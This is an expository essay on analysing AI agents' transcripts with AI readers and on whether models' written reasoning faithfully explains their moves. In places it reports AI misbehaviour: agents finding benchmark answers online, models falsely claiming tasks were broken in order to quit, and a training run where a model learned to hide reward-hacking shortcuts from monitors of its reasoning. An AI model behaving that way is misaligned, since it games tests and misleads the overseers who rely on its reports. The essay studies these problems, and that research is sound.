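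They began by reading some of the low-scoring transcripts themselves. In several, the model had called a step "too dangerous" or given up halfway. They tried searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but models refused in too many ways for this to work. So they defined four categories: the model made an honest attempt, refused at some point but still made real progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused throughout and never tried.

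Next, they gave an AI reader these definitions and a transcript, and asked it for a label, an explanation and the messages that supported the label. It had to read the whole transcript because a model may refuse at first and cooperate later. In early trials, the AI reader sometimes started solving the cybersecurity task instead of grading the attempt, so the instructions had to specify that it should only grade.

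People then check a sample by hand, usually with two measures. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged runs that really belong in the category. Recall ($R$) is the share of runs belonging in the category that the AI reader flagged. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On a sample of 400 transcripts, the AI reader scored 0.998 for telling refusals from attempts, and it chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. Few labelling tasks are easier, and a single researcher supplied the correct answers. The check also showed that some models quit by claiming that the task was unsolvable or that the test computer was broken. Dubois and colleagues widened the third category to include this, then tested the revised AI reader on the same sample. A fresh sample would have been a fairer test, because the old one had helped shape the new definition.

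Researchers who don't know the categories in advance can add an "other" label, ask for an explanation each time, and group the explanations afterwards. Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, can group them automatically. Transluce also designed it to turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a step-by-step test that a model can apply.

UK AISI built another tool, Inspect Scout, with the company Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. It comes with ready-made AI readers for refusals, calls to missing tools, and signs that a model knows it is being tested. In October 2026, UK AISI added Transect, which is meant to help people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

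### What the scores had hidden

Several of the most useful discoveries were faults in the tests. Transluce's *Introducing Docent* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, kept calling software packages that weren't installed in the InterCode benchmark. Adding them raised its score from 68.6% to 78%. Part of GPT-4o's apparent weakness came from the test setup, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

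UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from 2025, covers 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by nine models. One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts, and these counted as failures to solve the task. The model typed its apologies into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI staff noticed the refusals without an AI reader, by reading a few transcripts themselves. A simple graph of transcript lengths then showed a large cluster at around 800 messages.

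*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a project led from Princeton University, covers more kinds of task. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used Docent to examine 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The team also discovered that an official agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included examples copied from the test. It had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that agent and had to discard them all.

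Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked more closely at the same benchmark's airline tasks and judged 25 of the 50 to be faulty. In some, the answer key required the agent to cancel a booking when the airline's written policy forbade it. They scored each model by the share of tasks it got right five times out of five. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average score over 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means the models had averaged 1.6% on the faulty ones.

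The increase may be slightly too large. The team looked for faults first in tasks that nearly every model failed, so it may have removed a few that were merely hard. But reviewers at Amazon separately flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks, so most of the faults are probably real.

Kirgis and colleagues also found a difference that the scores didn't show. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on the valid tasks, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules.

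### Failures need successes beside them

ARC Prize's May study looked for errors in games that the models had mostly lost. Kapoor and colleagues show why the successful runs matter too. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, every successful run contained at least one error in using a tool, as did 97.7% of failed runs. Someone who read only the failed runs might well have blamed these errors for the failures.

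The definition of a category can also create a link with failure. On AssistantBench, a web-browsing benchmark, the AI reader found that a crash or similar obstacle had affected 56.4% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful ones. This difference does little to explain the failures, because the category covers only runs that ended without a final answer, and those could hardly have succeeded.

Even a real difference doesn't show what caused the failures. Agents that corrected a mistake were about 1.5 to 3 times as likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Correcting mistakes probably helps, but mistakes may also be easier to correct on easy tasks.

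### How often are AI readers right?

Kapoor and colleagues checked 116 flagged runs by hand, from three benchmarks. Precision was 0.87 on one, 0.94 on another and 1.00 on the third. They did not measure recall because looking for missed cases would have meant reading long transcripts in full. Their samples were also small. For a precision $p$ measured on $n$ runs, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

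$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The figure of 0.87 comes from 49 runs, so its margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With 400 runs, it would be about 3 points. The margin depends on how many runs people check and hardly at all on how many the AI reader labelled, so a few hundred careful checks can be enough even for a study of a million games.

Raw agreement between two readers can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of runs on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

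$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two readers agree on 80 of 100 runs and would agree on 50 by chance. Kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$, so they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. Correcting for chance matters most when the behaviour is rare. If each reader flags two runs out of 100 and they never flag the same one, they still agree on 96 runs. They would agree on slightly more than 96 by chance, so kappa is just below zero.

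The study by Kirgis and colleagues has a real case with the same numbers as the first example. They had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for faulty airline tasks, then compared the results with their own judgments. They published the counts, so readers can calculate kappa.

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Agreement with the team | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's reviewers | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 82% | 0.64 |
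| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 72% | 0.44 |

Claude's agreement with the team, measured by kappa, was almost as high as that of another group of people, but its mistakes were more often in one direction. Both models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. The team saw the models' labels before making its final decisions, which may have made the models look slightly better than they were.

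Two AI readers can also make the same mistake. GPT-5 and Claude both flagged 29 of the tasks, but the team had judged at least six of those to be sound. Kapoor and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 between GPT-5 and an earlier Claude model, which shows that the two were consistent with each other but is weaker evidence that they were right.

Researchers can correct a total for these errors if they know both precision and recall:

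$$\text{true cases} \approx \text{flagged cases} \times \frac{P}{R}$$

For GPT-5, this gives $35 \times 0.66 / 0.92 \approx 25$, which matches the team's own count. But precision measured in one study may not hold in another, because it depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose 1% of a million games contain some behaviour, and an AI reader catches 95% of those games but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 9,500 games correctly and 19,800 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false.

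### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Finding the step that ruined a run is much harder than labelling the run as a refusal. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can find that step. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it consists of 184 failed runs by systems in which several AI agents work together. Annotators marked the earliest critical error in each run, and a model scores a point only if it names exactly that step. Models that read the whole log at once got 12.5% to 13.5% right in one set of results.

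Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame part of this on the logs in Who&When, which record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and history it received. They estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, even a developer couldn't reliably identify the error from such a log. They built a successor, TraceElephant, which has 220 failed runs with complete inputs. One of the three systems it covers is a single agent that fixes software, which is closer to a lone model playing a game.

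| What the AI reader had | Named the right component | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete transcript | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete transcript and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Someone reading a game replay without knowing what the harness sent to the model is in a similar position to the AI reader in the first row. The complete transcript improved step accuracy by about 13 points, far more than the reruns did.

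These scores are probably out of date, because the strongest AI readers in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Smaller models can also improve with training on this task. AgenTracer, for example, was trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps.

A perfect score may not be possible, because people don't fully agree on the right step. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and works with more than two readers. Alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then settled the uncertain cases by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps expert labels from several perspectives, since a failure can reasonably be attributed to more than one step.

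The definition of the decisive step also doesn't suit many games. For Chen and colleagues, it is the first step after which failure is certain:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}$$

A hypothetical puzzle level has a limit of 100 moves, and the player can undo any mistake and is always 12 moves from winning. The model adopts a false belief on move 5 and wastes every move after that. It could still win after move 88, because it has 12 moves left, but wasting move 89 makes failure certain. The formula therefore picks move 89, although a researcher would want to know about move 5. For games, annotators would do better to mark when the model first acted on the false belief and when the screen first contradicted it.

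### Hindsight from the answer key

An AI reader that is given the correct strategy may treat every departure from it as an error. Suppose the solution to a painting game is to turn the bucket and then pour. On move 3, the model playing the game presses an unfamiliar key to find out what it does. The move isn't part of the solution, but it's a sensible experiment for a player with no instructions.

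When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answers from the AI reader, its accuracy at naming the step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Their benchmark can't measure how much harm providing the answers does, because it contains only failed runs and so can't test whether the reader would find fault with good play that went on to win.

One remedy is to have an AI reader judge each move using only what the model had seen by then, and to bring in the key afterwards. Reading a 100-move game once means reading 100 frames, but judging each move separately, with all the frames up to that point, means reading $1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$. Much less reading is needed if a first AI reader uses the key to pick out suspicious moves and a second one judges only those moves without the key. Labelling winning games in the same way would also help show whether the "errors" are just ordinary exploration.

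### Explanations that sound right

A player's explanation of its failure may be fluent but wrong. In UK AISI's study, one model gave up with a long message that began "My dearest friend" and blamed its lack of access to certain program files. An AI reader that believed every such message would wrongly report many tests as broken. Some tests really are broken, as the missing packages on InterCode showed, so the AI reader has to compare each explanation with what the tools returned.

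The AI reader's explanation can be just as persuasive. Dubois and colleagues warn that AI readers sometimes report content that is clearly absent from the transcript. They recommend asking for the exact passage, so that a simple program can check that the quoted words appear in the transcript. But an AI reader can still draw a bad conclusion from a real quotation. Kirgis and colleagues required their AI readers to cite specific evidence, and 27% to 34% of the flagged tasks were still false alarms.

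AI readers may also prefer longer answers, or text from models similar to themselves. The second preference is a reason to use a reader from a different developer than the player, which ARC Prize did not consistently do in its May study. Researchers could also have the AI reader label each game twice, once with the player's text and once with only the screens and moves. If the two labels differ, a person should look at the game. Labeling twice roughly doubles the number of readings, and none of these studies reports trying it.

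People who check the AI reader's labels can also be swayed by them, so Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the labels from the checkers. The checkers then have to read each run themselves instead of going straight to the quoted passage, which means the same budget covers fewer runs.

### When the damage shows up late

On level 1 of ka59, Opus 4.7 formed its false theory about clicking, but the theory didn't stop it until level 2. An AI reader may blame the first move that visibly fails and miss the earlier mistake. Chen and colleagues found this pattern clearly in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. Their AI reader found the decisive step 8% of the time when it came in the first third of a run, 19% when it came in the middle third, and 52% when it came in the last. The other two systems showed no such trend, so the problem seems to depend on how a system works.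 Magentic-One often explores and changes its plans for a long time before an early mistake has visible effects.

Splitting transcripts into pieces could make this worse. Researchers often do it because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts, and UK AISI got more reliable labels by checking one message at a time. That works well for refusals, but if a cause is in one message and its effect is 200 messages later, an AI reader that sees them separately can't connect them. One AI reader could list the player's stated beliefs and the results that contradicted them for a second reader to work from, although any belief the first one missed would be lost.

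The strongest remedy is to go back to the suspected step, correct it and let the model play on from there. If the model wins, the step probably mattered. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to do this but couldn't afford it. In ARC-AGI-3, restoring the board is easy, but restoring the model's hidden reasoning may not be possible. The model may also play differently each time, so each suspected step needs several reruns.

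Reading transcripts costs much less than rerunning games. UK AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long, failed attempts for one kind of statement, or about 33p per attempt. Testing three suspected steps in a single game, with five half-game reruns per step, would cost about $2,600 at $342 per game, which is roughly what GPT-6 Astra's games cost at high effort. Even so, checking a million transcripts at UK AISI's price would cost about £330,000 for each kind of statement.

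## Experiments on whether the written reasoning explains the moves

When a model writes down a false belief and then makes a bad move, readers of the replay usually conclude that the belief caused the move. This conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The text is complete, so it leaves out nothing that mattered to the move.
2. The text reports what actually determined the move.
3. The reader, whether a person or an AI, interprets the text correctly.

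Researchers often assume, without testing it, that a model's written reasoning explains its behavior. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought (step-by-step written reasoning) also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

The written reasoning available for the models that now win at ARC-AGI-3 is incomplete because their providers withhold the reasoning traces. In the Provider Adapter runs, the models also relied on hidden reasoning from earlier turns. This hidden text may be the better evidence, since a study by Xiong and colleagues, cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), found that internal reasoning traces may be more faithful than visible outputs. Most of the experiments below used older or smaller models, so their exact figures may not hold for the latest ones.

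### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what determined its answer by adding a hint that might sway the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with the hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably made the difference. The researchers count how often the reasoning mentions the hint in such cases.

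Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this design in 2023. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that is otherwise critical of this research, explains the logic. If a model got from the question to the answer only through its written reasoning, anything that changed the answer would have to change the reasoning too. Turpin and colleagues found features of the prompt that changed the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning.

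In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic ran the test on models trained to reason, using six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Anthropic reported that the rate was often below 20%, but later papers sometimes make the result sound worse. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), for example, simply gives the rate as less than 20%.

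Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models give the same answer to two logically contradictory yes-or-no questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

The main objection to the hint test is that it treats an omission as a false report. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text can't contain everything that went into an answer. They found that many of the cases that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed longer reasoning.

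I think this objection would matter less to someone reading a replay, because an omission can mislead as badly as a false statement.

A remembered solution could work like a planted hint. If a model has seen a published playthrough of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the memory could guide its moves while its written reasoning describes an ordinary search for the rules. Claude Fable 5 revealed its knowledge of Pokémon in its notes, which is how Hu caught it, but the hint experiments suggest that many models would not mention such knowledge.

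Some of the influence may be in place before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small programs that learn to read information from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). The probes could predict whether the model would use a hint before it had written any reasoning, and they were as accurate as an AI monitor that read the whole trace.

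### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short, reworded or inserted mistakes into the written reasoning of Claude models, then checked whether the models still gave the same answer. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), the models could often reach the correct answer despite these changes.

If the answer stays the same when part of the reasoning is removed, the model didn't need all of the text, but the text may still have been accurate. Someone who already knows that seven eights are 56 can write out the addition correctly, and will still answer 56 if half of that working is removed. Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined their measure and argued that it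 partly reflects a model's accuracy.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a game. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. On each turn, it saw the whole grid as text but none of its earlier moves, then reasoned and chose one of four directions.

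In one experiment, the researchers showed the model one position but gave it the beginning of its reasoning from another, where it had made a different move. They then forced it to choose a move immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move it had made in the other position, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in the position shown.

In another experiment, they added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This usually changed its preferred move, though less often when it was already close to certain:

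| Probability the model gave its eventual move | How often the added sentence changed its preference |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. The text therefore strongly influenced this model's moves, and could influence them more than the grid did. This fits Hu's Pokémon run, in which a small model followed its own false note instead of what was on the screen.

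However, the model had usually settled on a move well before the sentence that announced it. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preference changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference had settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens.

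A line such as "So I should go right" can therefore match the move without showing when or why the model chose it. The earlier text may still have led to the choice, since borrowed reasoning had a strong effect even when the researchers used only its first tenth. A viewer who sees only the end of a trace could miss the text that led to the move.

### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Researchers can also compare what a model says about a game with how it plays. In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested models on six games, including NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly called this dangerous when asked in a separate conversation. Models also left the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game at once, even though they could explain that consequence when asked.

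Paglieri and colleagues called this the "knowing-doing" gap. One weakness in their evidence is that a question about rotten food directs the model's attention to the danger, while during the game the model has to recall the danger while dealing with everything else on the screen. The models also had to reply with only an action, so most of them could not first write out what followed from what they knew.

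Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, put the knowledge and the choice in the same reply. The player presses one of several buttons, each of which pays out a random reward with its own average, and tries to earn as much as possible over 50 presses. A standard algorithm for this game gives each button a score, which in a common form is

$$U_i = \bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

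Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the average reward from button $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, $t$ is the total number of presses, and $c$ controls how much the player explores. The score is higher for buttons the player has rarely tried. A button with $n_i = 0$ counts as having an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button at least once.

The researchers had Gemma2 27B, an open-weight Google model, write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and then choose. Its calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, the model still made the best choice only 21% of the time. In 58% of them (64% according to the paper's introduction), it made what the researchers call the greedy choice, which is the highest-scoring button among those already tried. The greedy choice can differ from the best one only when the best button is untried, so the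 model had worked out that it should try a new button but chose a familiar one.

If this were a replay, a reader who saw only the calculation would think the model understood the game. Making the model try every button at the start was enough to bring its performance close to the algorithm's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can also avoid the gap by writing the algorithm and having an outside program run it. That may partly explain why models did so much better at ARC-AGI-3 when they could write and run code.

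*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and smaller models. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and chose correctly in 42% of those. Random picks would be right a third of the time, so its correct reasoning seems to have had little effect on its choices.

### Newer measurements of the gap

The largest recent test covers games, customer service, web browsing and coding. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, took 19,663 situations, most of them from three text-based simulators. They asked 18 systems for the next action and, separately, for facts such as what the player was carrying or whether the last action had worked. Seventeen of the systems chose from a list without writing any reasoning. The other was GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, with these results:

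| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right | 84.4% | 9.9% |
| At least one fact wrong | 4.0% | 1.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol got all the facts right in 94% of situations. Its actions were wrong about 10% of the time in those situations and about 30% of the time in the rest. Misreading a situation made a wrong action much more likely, but misreadings were so rare that about 85% of its wrong actions came when it had all the facts right.

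The facts they asked about may also leave out something the model needed to know. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by generating situations in which the facts fully determined the right action. Some systems could read every fact and choose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both at once. A program that combined the systems' own answers picked the right action at least 96% of the time.

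In more natural situations, the systems often lacked an intermediate goal. In ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks, telling a system called JEV its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while telling it facts added at most 5. ARC Prize had seen something similar in May, when Opus 4.7 learned the controls of the games cd82 and cn04 but not what to do with them.

Okcu and colleagues looked for the same gap inside gpt-oss-20b. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and inferred from its past moves how much it valued each state. Let $q(s)$ be the estimated probability that the model represents the game as being in state $s$, $T(s,a)$ the state that follows after move $a$, and $g$ the value of a state. The gap for a move $a$ is

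$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

If going right had an expected value of 0.7 and going up had 0.4, a model that went up would have a gap of 0.3. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move before reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have brought the moves closer to what the model already represented.

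Those estimates are rough. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four directions would predict 25%. The model's written or spoken account of the game gives simpler evidence. The researchers describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but chose that direction anyway. They also tracked 682 changes in the model's preferred move. The accuracy of its answers about the current state changed in only 14 of them, so a change of move rarely came with a corrected mistake about the grid.

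### Board positions that a model never writes down

A model can also represent things that appear nowhere in its text. The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture pieces by flipping them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves. Probes could recover the contents of each square from the model's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a piece, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it used this information to predict moves.

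Their probes had to be fairly complex, so the probes may have worked out some of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that much simpler probes worked if they were trained to label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Karvonen (2024) used the same approach to find board positions and an estimate of the players' skill inside a model trained on written chess games.

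Later research questioned how much these models understood. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argued that the Othello model worked out the board with many narrow rules rather than one general method. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave Othello models further training on new tasks to see what they had learned to treat as important. When the models reconstructed a board incorrectly, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. The models seemed to have learned which moves were legal better than they had learned the full position.

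Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the information controls its moves. In the grid game, Okcu and colleagues found activations that predicted how firmly gpt-oss-20b had decided on a move. Pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked 20.8% of the time at best, far less often than adding one sentence to the text. The researchers note that other edits might have worked better.

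These results make a chess model's commentary harder to interpret. An engine can show that a sentence about the board is false, but the model may still represent the position correctly in its activations. A model could also write a true sentence about a square and then choose its move without using that information. For hosted models, only people inside the company can examine the activations.

### What happened when training acted on the text

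Training can also make a model's text less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google didn't use the run for any released model. Google looked at how the model wrote about reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

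During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

The 61% figure does not measure a fall in the number of shortcuts the model mentioned. Features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves rose by that much, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. Much of the 61% would then come from the model saying less about each shortcut.

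Someone reading only the text would have thought the model was becoming better behaved. Game replays could mislead readers in the same way. A model that looked up a game online, as GPT-5.5 appears to have done in one of Rodionov's runs, might not mention it in its notes if it had learned not to discuss such behaviour. Readers can't rule this out unless they know what the provider penalised in training, but they can still check the tool calls.

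### How well can a reader judge the reasoning?

Even with the full text, a reader may not be able to tell faithful from unfaithful reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model that judged only the text with a method that also tracked the internal computation of the model that wrote it, word by word. The second method improved balanced accuracy by 28.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful examples and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so a judge can't score well just by giving the more common answer.

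Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes also did better than the AI monitor once the model had finished its reasoning. Both results suggest that some evidence of unfaithfulness is in the model's activations but not in its written reasoning. But these methods need access to the activations, so outsiders can use them only on open-weight models.

### Text that the model needs

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that researchers often ask too much of written reasoning. METR accepts that readers can't take everything in it at face value. But developers monitoring a model need only enough information to notice what it is doing, and METR's experiments suggested that the reasoning might provide it.

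METR recommends thinking of the written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring a lot of memory or planning. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it. Planning a 30-move route through a maze without writing anything down is much harder, so the plan is more likely to appear in the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* similarly argues that the difficulty of a task affects how much the reasoning matters to the answer.

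The button game supports this view. With ten buttons, the larger Gemma models tried 65% of them when they reasoned first and 25% when they didn't, so the reasoning changed how they played. It wasn't a reliable guide to each choice, though, since Gemma2 27B often didn't follow its own calculations.

Under ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, a model's notes are its only way to keep a rule after the early frames are gone. Analysts could test a note by deleting it and letting the model play on. If the model then forgets the rule, it was relying on the note. They could also replace the rule in the note with a false one and see whether the moves follow it, as Okcu and colleagues did with single sentences.

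The text beside an easy move is less reliable as an explanation of that move, because the model could probably have made it without writing anything. Which moves are easy depends on the model. A stronger model may be able to plan ten moves ahead without writing them down, so its text could reveal less about how it played a level that a weaker model had to work through in writing.

### The same dispute about people

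Psychologists had a similar argument about whether people can report why they do things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about what would cause it, much as an observer would.

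Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on how researchers obtain it. People can give useful evidence about the steps they take to solve a problem by saying what they are thinking as they work. They are much less reliable when asked afterwards what caused their behaviour, particularly if they never paid attention to those causes.

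Under their distinction, a note that a model writes while working out a move resembles thinking aloud, while an explanation that an analyst requests after the game resembles the shoppers' answers. The comparison is imperfect, because hint experiments show that models leave out influences even from reasoning they write as they go. But a model reads its earlier words as it continues, so those words can directly affect its next move. Researchers can rewrite them and run the same position again, which psychologists cannot do with a person's thoughts.
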